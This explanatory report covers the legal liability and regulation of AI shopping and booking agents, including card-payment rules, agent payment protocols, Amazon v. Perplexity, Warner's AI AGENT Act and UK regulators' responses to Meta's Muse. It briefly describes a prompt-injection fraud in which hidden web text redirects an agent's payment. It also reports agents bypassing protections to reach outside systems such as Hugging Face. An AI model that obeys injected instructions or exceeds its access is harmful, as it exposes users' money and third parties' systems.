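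Card companies can choose to cover more losses than the law requires. American Express has committed to covering erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, an article by the technology company Evotek. The value of such a promise depends on what counts as an error. If an agent books a hotel for the wrong date, the card company can easily recognise the mistake as long as it can see the original request, but it is harder to tell whether booking a dull hotel was an error.

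In the third version, a fraudster hides text on a web page telling the agent that the hotel requires payment to a different account. If this prompt injection makes the agent reveal the card number and the fraudster then uses it, the payment is probably unauthorised in the US, and the caps protect the traveller. The answer is less certain if the agent itself sends $1,350 to the fraudster. For debit cards, the CFPB's commentary on Regulation E covers someone who obtained the access device by fraud, but this fraudster never had it. The commentary on credit cards is wider and includes someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, so a traveller who paid by credit card has a better argument. The traveller could also dispute the charge because no room exists.

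In the UK, banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending money to another UK account since October 2024. Freshfields notes that the sending and receiving institutions split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim, and suggests that regulators might treat fraud involving agents in a similar way. The existing scheme is an awkward fit for the traveller's case because the fraudster deceived the software, and the traveller may never have seen the false instruction. It also doesn't cover card payments or transfers abroad.

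Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation, generally on purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. It would normally cover a traveller who pays a fake hotel and gets no room. But the consumer organisation Which? warned the FCA that a bank may deny liability if an agent acts as a middleman, because section 75 requires a direct link between the cardholder, the card issuer and the seller. The risk is greatest when the agent's provider charges the traveller's card and then makes its own payment to the hotel.

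### How payment protocols record permission

Many of these disputes depend on what the user permitted. Technology companies and card networks have published protocols (shared technical rules) for agents' payments that can record this permission. The most explicit is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, which uses cryptographically signed digital documents called mandates. In the first published version, a booking made while the traveller was away would work as follows.

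1. The agent turns the request into an intent mandate. This contains a plain-language description of what the agent understood and an expiry time. It can also list permitted sellers and require that the purchase be refundable.
2. The traveller reviews the mandate and signs it with a key stored on a phone or another device, typically after a fingerprint or face check.
3. The agent shows the mandate to the hotel, which can check the signature and ask the traveller to confirm if the request is unclear.
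4. The hotel prepares a cart with the room, dates and total price, and signs it as a promise to honour those terms.
5. The agent completes the purchase on the strength of the intent mandate. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and that the traveller was absent.

The procedure is safer if the traveller is present, because the traveller sees the finished cart and signs a cart mandate for that exact room and price. In the hotel example, the $1,350 total would appear on the screen before the traveller signed.

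OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025, relies on a restricted token rather than a mandate signed by the user. In its original design, the buyer confirms an order in ChatGPT. OpenAI then sends the payment details to the seller's payment processor with an allowance that specifies one seller, one checkout session, a maximum amount and an expiry time. The processor returns a token that works only within those limits, so the seller can't charge more than the order or use the card again. The token does less to stop the agent from proposing the wrong room, because the allowance is based on the order the buyer confirmed.

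Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly identifies the agent. The agent signs its requests to a seller's website, and the seller checks the signature against a registered key. The signature applies to one site and expires quickly, so a thief can't reuse it on another site. Visa's network rules cover the user's permission. As Goodwin describes them, a provider must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep records of the transaction. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents and issues each one a card token tied to that agent and to the user's consent. In 2026 Mastercard and Google added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user approved.

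A provider that follows the network rules will probably avoid network fines, but Goodwin notes that it can still face claims from users whose agents exceeded their authority. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that lower fees will lead agents away from cards to newer payment systems, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value). Those systems may lack chargebacks, and it is uncertain how far Regulation E covers them.

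### What a signature can and cannot prove

A valid signature shows that someone with control of the traveller's key approved a particular text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the traveller read it carefully or that it matched what the traveller wanted. If the agent misread 3/10 as March 10 and put that date in the mandate, a traveller who signed without noticing would be worse off in a dispute than one who had signed nothing.

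A signed limit of $300 a night would be strong evidence against the provider that the agent exceeded its authority by paying more. But cryptography cannot settle what a loose limit such as "around $300" allows, and somebody still has to compare the mandate with the purchase before the money moves. A fixed program can enforce a maximum price in a numerical field. If the limit appears only in a sentence, another language model may have to interpret it, and that model can also make mistakes.

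Even a perfect record may not shift the loss to a US bank. The CFPB's commentary protects a consumer who has told the bank that another person's transfers are "no longer authorized". It does not deal with a mandate capped at $900, under which some transfers are authorised and others are not. Article 4A does cover such limits for business accounts. A bank that relies on a security procedure must also have complied with any written agreement or instruction from the customer that restricts payments. Signed mandates would be far more valuable if a similar rule for consumers made banks bear the loss on any payment above a limit they had agreed to enforce. Banks might respond by refusing to accept such limits, so the rule would work best alongside a duty to offer them.

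### What financial regulators have done

The UK's FCA has gone further than US regulators. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), issued on 24 November, sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet it controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

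Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible when they buy an AI system from somebody else. A company cannot avoid regulation by calling itself a technology company, and it may need the FCA's authorisation if its agents provide payment services or arrange credit. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate guidance for consumers, in which the FCA mentions two ways to control an agent: approving each transaction, or letting it act within set limits. None of this decides who pays for the traveller's overspend, but it does make it harder for a bank to say that it never considered that an agent might overspend.

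The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) also gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the regulator's supervision of firms, contacts with industry and testing programmes. In late November the regulator stressed that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026). By that standard, a price cap inside the payment token is presumably better practice than one only in the agent's prompt.

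The UK's payment rules may change. In March 2026 the FCA said it would consider whether payments by agents require new regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) called its most concrete policy commitment on the subject yet. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July, concluded that consumers must be able to give agents authority that is limited, verifiable and easy to revoke. By October the FCA was planning a framework to cover delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The FCA also intends to bring firms, technology providers and policymakers together in an "Agentic Policy Sprint".

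US financial regulators have mostly left existing rules alone. Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, and warned companies against using agents to escape blame. The Consumer Bankers Association had predicted in January that federal action was unlikely in the short term, and suggested that industry write private network rules instead.

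US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act in June 2026. His office's announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), describes an FTC registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. Warner also wrote to the Treasury Secretary to encourage rules on agents in financial services. A registry would help a hotel or bank recognise a legitimate agent, but it would not by itself change the rule that makes consumers liable when someone they trusted with a card spends too much.

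## Whether an agent may use a website that does not want it

An agent has to get into a seller's website before it can pay for anything, and some sellers want to keep agents out. In the United States, a seller is generally free to block any agent it can detect. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the AI company Perplexity and against Amazon, which made it harder for sellers to use computer-crime law against the companies that build agents. The ruling left other claims open, and Amazon has turned to contract law. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, now before the Senate, would require the largest platforms to admit agents.

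### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, which the courts call the Assistant. A customer who is logged in to Amazon can tell it to find and buy a product. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and return instructions on where to go next. The browser follows those instructions, so only the customer's computer exchanges data with Amazon.

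Browsers normally send each website a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the visiting software. Perplexity declined to use a string that would identify the Assistant, so the Assistant's visits looked like an ordinary shopper's.

According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon traces its dispute with Perplexity to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon also alleges that it contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September to say that Comet was not permitted on its site.

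Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025. Its complaint compared Perplexity to an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon was using legal threats to block innovation, and called this bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025).

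Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA carries criminal penalties but also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law-firm briefing, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of it, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

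On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction barring the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whether or not Amazon's customers had given theirs. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supported this view. Power Ventures let people manage several social networks in one place, and it sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. The appeals court held the company liable under the CFAA because it continued after Facebook told it to stop.

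### Who "accesses" a website

Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states. At the hearing in June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law that Congress passed decades before AI agents like this existed, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The court vacated the injunction on 4 August.

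The judges found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so they did not have to decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word as meaning a person or an organisation. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so only the customer or Perplexity could have accessed Amazon. Access means entering the computer system itself, and Perplexity's servers communicated only with the customer's computer. The customer had therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

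The court distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same ground. Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the judges in that case had assumed there was access and concentrated on authorisation. The court found Meta's dispute with BrandTotal more similar. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does far more than that extension, but neither developer's servers contacted the website directly.

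The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. The claim under California law failed for similar reasons. That statute defines access more broadly, but it too depends on who accessed the computer or caused the access.

A court must also weigh the harm to each side before it grants an injunction. Cooley reports that Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, and the judges found its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

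The reasoning fits the words of the statute, but it relies heavily on the route that data takes. Perplexity designed the Assistant, and its servers worked out where the browser should go. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting below McCarthy's article, recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers ran to buy up scarce tickets, and it kept helping them as they used it. He expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps, and to treat the provider as the one acting once its help passes some undefined point.

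### What remains open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon would probably lose its claims under two statutes. It wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and courts in other parts of the country need not follow its decision.

The result might be different for agents that, unlike the Assistant, run on their provider's servers and open websites from there. If the traveller's booking agent worked that way, the provider's machines would contact the hotel's website directly, as Power Ventures' machines did with Facebook, and the provider would have a weaker defence. If the agent ran in a browser on the traveller's laptop instead, the provider would be in much the same position as Perplexity.

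Cooley notes that greater autonomy could also change the outcome. In Amazon's case, customers told the Assistant what to do on a particular site. If a traveller instead asks an agent for "a hotel in New York" and it picks a booking site the traveller has never heard of, it would be hard to argue that the traveller intentionally accessed that site. If the software does not count as a person and the provider's servers never connected to the site, the CFAA might not apply to anyone.

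The ruling protects Perplexity by treating the customer as the one who accessed Amazon, which raises the question of whether the customer is liable. A customer with an open account is probably safe from a computer-crime claim. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed access do not violate the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose. A customer who sent an agent back after Amazon had closed their account would face a greater risk.

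Users are more likely to get into trouble under contract law. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms can bind a customer who has never read them, much as the booking bound the traveller. A website is unlikely to sue over one hotel room because it would struggle to prove any loss. But it could close the traveller's account or, if its terms allow, cancel the booking.

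A contract claim against a provider is harder to bring but could be much larger. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had itself agreed to the terms or had wrongfully induced customers to break theirs. Ropes & Gray cites the precedent of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won an important CFAA ruling, but a court later found it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

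Ropes & Gray also lists unfair competition and trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone else's property (here, Amazon's servers). For trespass, California courts require proof that the visitor impaired the computer system or its use, and an agent that loads pages at a shopper's pace may cause no such impairment.

### Amazon's next moves

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court refused on 10 September.

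Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the original case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The allegation is so far unproven, but the August ruling depended on how those servers behave, so proof that they had contacted Amazon directly could revive the claim under the CFAA.

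Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, the evening before it filed the complaint. Meta had refused Amazon's request to leave its store out of the service. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin points out that both moves rest on contract law, not hacking law. The block also shows that a website doesn't always need a court order to keep an agent out. Amazon detected Muse even though, according to Amazon, it does not identify itself while browsing.

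### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, citing that month's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identifies four parts in the bill as introduced: a right to delegate, a duty on platforms to admit agents, duties on agents, and registration with the FTC. The June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows how each part was meant to work, though the introduced bill may differ in detail.

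Under the draft, users of a large online platform could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage settings and handle posts for them "on the same terms as a user". The user must expressly authorise the agent within a defined scope and be able to withdraw permission. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. That would include Amazon but not the website of a single New York hotel.

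Large platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They could charge for heavy use, in proportion to its cost and risk, and set privacy and security standards. A platform that turned an agent away under those standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could also appeal to the FTC. Platforms could refuse agents that repeatedly facilitated fraud or whose providers had not registered. A platform that connected its own agent to its services would have to offer rivals an equivalent connection.

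The bill would not fully settle the dispute over Comet. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not deal with agents that operate a user's browser and appear to the website as the user. It provides a separate means of access for registered agents. Perplexity could demand this access from Amazon, but it would have to identify its agent.

In return for access, agents would owe users duties like a trustee's. The draft forbids an agent to benefit itself at the user's expense, to cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or to act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. An agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that the user can see. It may not use personal data for advertising, or pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific consent. No contract, terms of service or click-through consent can waive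 these duties.

The agent that booked the $450 room against a $300 limit would have breached the draft's rules, but the traveller might still get nothing. The draft requires providers to take "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply, and it attributes breaches to the provider only when they form a "pattern or practice", so a single bad booking may not qualify. Users could complain to the FTC, which could seek penalties, but the draft gives them no right to sue the provider.

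Providers would have to register before their agents used the new interfaces. They could register by vouching for their own compliance, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear about whether the agent could operate in the meantime. The FTC could deregister providers that broke the rules. People who run an agent for themselves also count as providers, so a hobbyist with an agent on a home computer would apparently have to register with a federal agency.

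### What the bill omits

The bill does not say who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine gives an example close to the traveller's, in which a request to "book a good hotel in New York" leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The bill also does not say when an agent's purchase binds its user. The June draft leaves mistakes to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm from agents that act through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's remit covers harm to businesses and the government but does not mention consumers.

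The bill also does not specify who pays if a prompt injection attack succeeds, though its duty to safeguard data would require some defence against such attacks. It leaves sellers' conduct largely unregulated. A hotel might write its page so that agents rank it highly, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to be hard to distinguish persuading an agent from interfering with it.

The bill is unlikely to become law in its present form. The record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor and the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation as the committee that received the bill. If this Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and a senator would have to introduce it again.

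### Whether platforms should have to admit agents

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta replies that the details go into secure storage and that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. An agent that poses as a customer also makes fraud checks harder, and sellers often bear the loss when a buyer disputes a card payment. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that requiring platforms to admit agents might give attackers more ways in.

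These are good reasons for agents to identify themselves and meet security standards. They are weaker reasons for a complete ban, because a platform could admit agents that meet the standards and refuse the rest.

Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping agents out. It complains that they bypass the personalised parts of its pages. It also sells advertising alongside its search results, and an agent that looks only for the best price has no use for sponsored listings. Lost advertising revenue could lead platforms to raise prices or charge agents for access, so shoppers might not keep all the savings from using agents, but they have never had a duty to look at advertisements.

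Supporters of agents stress competition. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon, which has its own shopping assistants, wanted to stifle AI rivals. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* argues that truly independent agents could counter dominant platforms by finding better deals and getting users past manipulative designs. Two civil-liberties groups, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, instead warned in a joint brief that Amazon's reading of computer-crime law would chill journalism and research in the public interest, according to the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) page.

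The two sides' interests conflict most directly over identification. If agents must declare themselves and websites can still refuse them, a dominant retailer can shut out every agent except its own, but letting agents hide deprives retailers of a useful safeguard against fraud. The bill pairs disclosure with a right of entry, which it limits to very large platforms. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a traveller whose agent cannot enter one hotel's website can usually book elsewhere, while a ban by Amazon closes off a large part of online shopping.

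The right of entry would benefit users much less if agents did not also owe them a duty of loyalty. A booking agent that earns commission from certain hotels could steer a traveller towards those hotels as easily as a platform's sponsored results do, and the traveller would not even see the alternatives.

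## How regulators apply consumer and data protection law to agents

A company whose booking agent quietly steers travellers towards hotels that pay it commission may already be breaking the law, even without the duty of loyalty in Senator Warner's bill. Consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead their customers, and data protection law limits how they use personal data. Both apply to businesses that use agents to serve customers, such as a hotel whose agent handles refund requests, and to companies that sell consumers a personal agent to shop or book for them. The law on customer service agents is fairly settled, but in late 2026 regulators were still working out what it requires for personal agents.

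### When a company's agent misinforms a customer

The best-known case, a dispute over a few hundred dollars, began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot, a traveller could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the answer linked to an Air Canada page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim.

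Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

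To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

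The decision does not bind other courts. The chatbot was also simpler than an AI agent, because it only gave information, and Air Canada offered no evidence of how it worked. Still, giving a chatbot more to do does not seem a good reason to free an airline from responsibility. Moffatt had a screenshot to support his claim, but a guest who got similar advice from a hotel's agent by telephone might have no evidence to show a tribunal, since only the hotel would hold the action log.

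The UK's CMA takes a similar position in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. According to *Agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm TLT, the CMA published the guidance on 9 March 2026 together with a wider policy paper. A business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business should tell customers they are dealing with AI where this could affect their decisions, and set up the agent to respect their legal rights, for example when they ask for a refund.

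The CMA also expects people to keep checking the agent after launch. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, another law-firm briefing, describes regular human-led reviews of marketing materials, price information and the handling of refunds and complaints. If an agent breaks the rules, the business must correct its workflow promptly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable people. An agent with a faulty instruction can misstate the refund policy to every guest who asks, and so mislead more people than a receptionist who makes the same mistake.

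The guidance is not law, but the statutes behind it are strict. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if the company did not mean to mislead anyone. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide without going to court that a company broke consumer law. It can then order compensation and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A London hotel whose agent promised refunds on non-refundable rooms could not defend itself by blaming the language model.

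This test works less well when the guest's own agent reads the hotel's website. Parliament had in mind an average consumer who reads and weighs information, but a web page can mislead software without misleading a person. Hidden text that pushes agents towards expensive rooms might still break the law because it changes what the consumer buys, but no UK court appears to have decided this.

### Personal agents and the launch of Muse

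On 30 October 2026, the four British regulators in the DRCF issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. It described how existing law applies to personal agents, what each regulator was doing and how they would work together, but it created no new duties. The statement came in the weeks before Meta launched Muse, the assistant that Amazon had blocked from its store.

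On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. The letter, published the same day (DRCF, 2026), updated ministers on this work and set out what the regulators expected of companies bringing personal agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score*, a blog post by a specialist in digital government (Loosemore, 2026), quotes the letter's main complaint, which was that some companies had approached the regulators early, but engagement had not been "consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

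Muse went live in the UK on 24 November, and the CMA (2026) issued a statement that day on what the sellers of such agents owe their customers. A company must present an agent as it works in practice. It should explain the agent's risks and limitations at sign-up and, during use, tell people what could follow from giving the agent more access to their information or more freedom to act. Customers need an easy way to control that access and freedom. The terms and conditions must be fair and should not surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

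These principles partly resolve the case of the traveller whose agent booked a non-refundable room at $450 a night. If the provider had advertised that the agent never exceeds a user's budget, but had only stated the budget in the language model's prompt, the advertisement would probably be misleading, because a limit set that way can fail. The provider should arguably also have warned that the agent might accept non-refundable rates, and offered a setting that requires approval for them. A clause deep in the contract that made the traveller pay for all the agent's mistakes would be the kind of surprise the CMA objects to.

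Several weeks of talks with the CMA led Meta to change Muse's terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not identify the clauses, so outsiders cannot judge how much users gained. It also made no finding that the earlier terms were unlawful. The talks continue, and the CMA plans to watch closely how Muse works in practice.

On the same day, Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said Meta had been told before the launch that users must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" the use of their data, according to Faisal's *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (2026). The FCA also reminded technology companies that day to check whether their agents provide regulated financial services, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026).

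The regulators' legal powers differ from what they have requested so far.

| Body | What it can compel | What it has only asked for |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Information for an investigation, an end to unlawful practices, compensation, and fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Talks before launch, and the changes to Muse's terms |
| ICO | Information and audits, an end to unlawful use of data, and fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Evidence on how companies manage agents, and commitments from model developers |
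| DRCF | Nothing, because it has no powers of its own | Early and open contact with all the relevant regulators |

No general rule required Meta to get approval from these regulators before it launched Muse. The closest requirement is under data protection law, where a company planning a high-risk use of personal data must first assess the risks and, if it cannot reduce them enough, consult the ICO before starting. Regulators' requests also put more pressure on Meta than the table shows, because it was negotiating with a regulator that could later fine it.

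### When an agent chooses its own data

In January 2026 the ICO published a report on how agents might develop over the next five years. According to Turner's *New ICO Report Urges Caution on Agentic AI*, the ICO imagined personal shopping agents that buy things proactively with a consumer's payment details, and warned that agents might process more personal information than they need. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* notes that the ICO described the report as early-stage thinking. Three parts of data protection law are especially hard to apply when software decides at run time which data to use.

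The principle of purpose limitation requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Companies must also use no more data than those purposes require. A hotel's booking form can comply easily because someone chose its fields in advance. But suppose a British traveller lets a booking agent search their email for the dates of a conference, and the agent finds a letter about a hip operation. If it then looks only for rooms with step-free access, it has used health data, which the law protects more strictly, without anyone at the provider deciding that it should. The provider could define its purpose as helping the user with tasks, but that would be too broad to limit anything.

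The ICO says organisations still control what an agent may do and what information it can reach, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The provider could give the booking agent access to the traveller's calendar but not the inbox. This would prevent the problem, but it would also stop the agent from finding a loyalty number in an old email. Companies that met the regulators at a series of events also suggested limiting how long an agent's authority lasts, according to a DRCF summary (2026). For example, an agent's authority to search for a mortgage would end once the customer had one.

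The law also divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. The traveller is usually neither, because the law exempts purely personal activities. If a hotel rents a refund agent from a provider, the hotel is probably the controller and the provider its processor. But the agent might check a guest against an outside fraud database without any instruction from the hotel. The provider has then arguably determined how to use the data, which would make it a controller for that use. A guest who wants to see or correct the record might have to ask the hotel, the provider and the database company in turn.

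The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. The rules cover decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and are made without meaningful human involvement. Companies can now make most such decisions on most of the usual legal grounds, with tighter conditions for health and other sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them challenge it and have a human intervene. EU law still bans such decisions by default, with some exceptions.

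An agent may take a dozen steps to refuse a refund, and it is not obvious which of them is the decision. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. UK courts need not follow that judgment, but by the same reasoning, one agent's fraud score could be the decision even if a second agent writes the refusal.

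Read literally, the rules would require the provider to give the traveller these safeguards for every unsupervised booking, because a purchase creates a contract, which is a legal effect. The safeguards would be of limited use, since an employee of the provider could review the $450 room booking but could not make the hotel cancel it. If the traveller approved the room beforehand, the booking would probably fall outside the rules.

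### The ICO's enquiries, call for evidence and planned code

The ICO, now legally the Information Commission, announced its next steps on 8 October 2026 in "ICO secures changes from leading AI developers as scrutiny extends to AI agents". Ten developers had made or promised improvements, including clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026), the ICO had chosen an eleventh, xAI, but paused that work after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

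Most of these changes concern the models underneath agents. On agents themselves, the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems, including Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". In the commentary *AI agents*, Neely (2026), an Australian governance adviser, cautions that these were enquiries and commitments, and that the ICO had penalised nobody and found no breach.

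On the same day the ICO opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page document covers six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. For each theme the ICO explains the difficulty, states its expectations and asks for evidence. It uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

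Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Eight concern transparency, including summaries that show what an agent did and whose data it used. In others, the ICO asks how companies keep tamper-evident logs that identify the agent behind each action, how such logs support decisions made in several stages, and what developers should tell deployers so that everyone knows who the controller is. Only three concern fairness and purpose limitation. In one of these, the ICO asks for real examples of companies assessing whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, which suggests that it has not seen many.

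The responses will feed into the planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO must take into account when it enforces the law. Lawyers had expected the code during 2026. In mid-November the ICO still called its guidance on the subject "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising that also looks at agents acting for consumers.

### Enforcement in the United States and Australia

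In the United States, the FTC relies mainly on section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Most of its cases related to AI agents have been about exaggerated advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service matched a human lawyer unless it had evidence. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold software that it said could replace human sales and customer-service staff. According to the complaint, some small businesses lost as much as $250,000.

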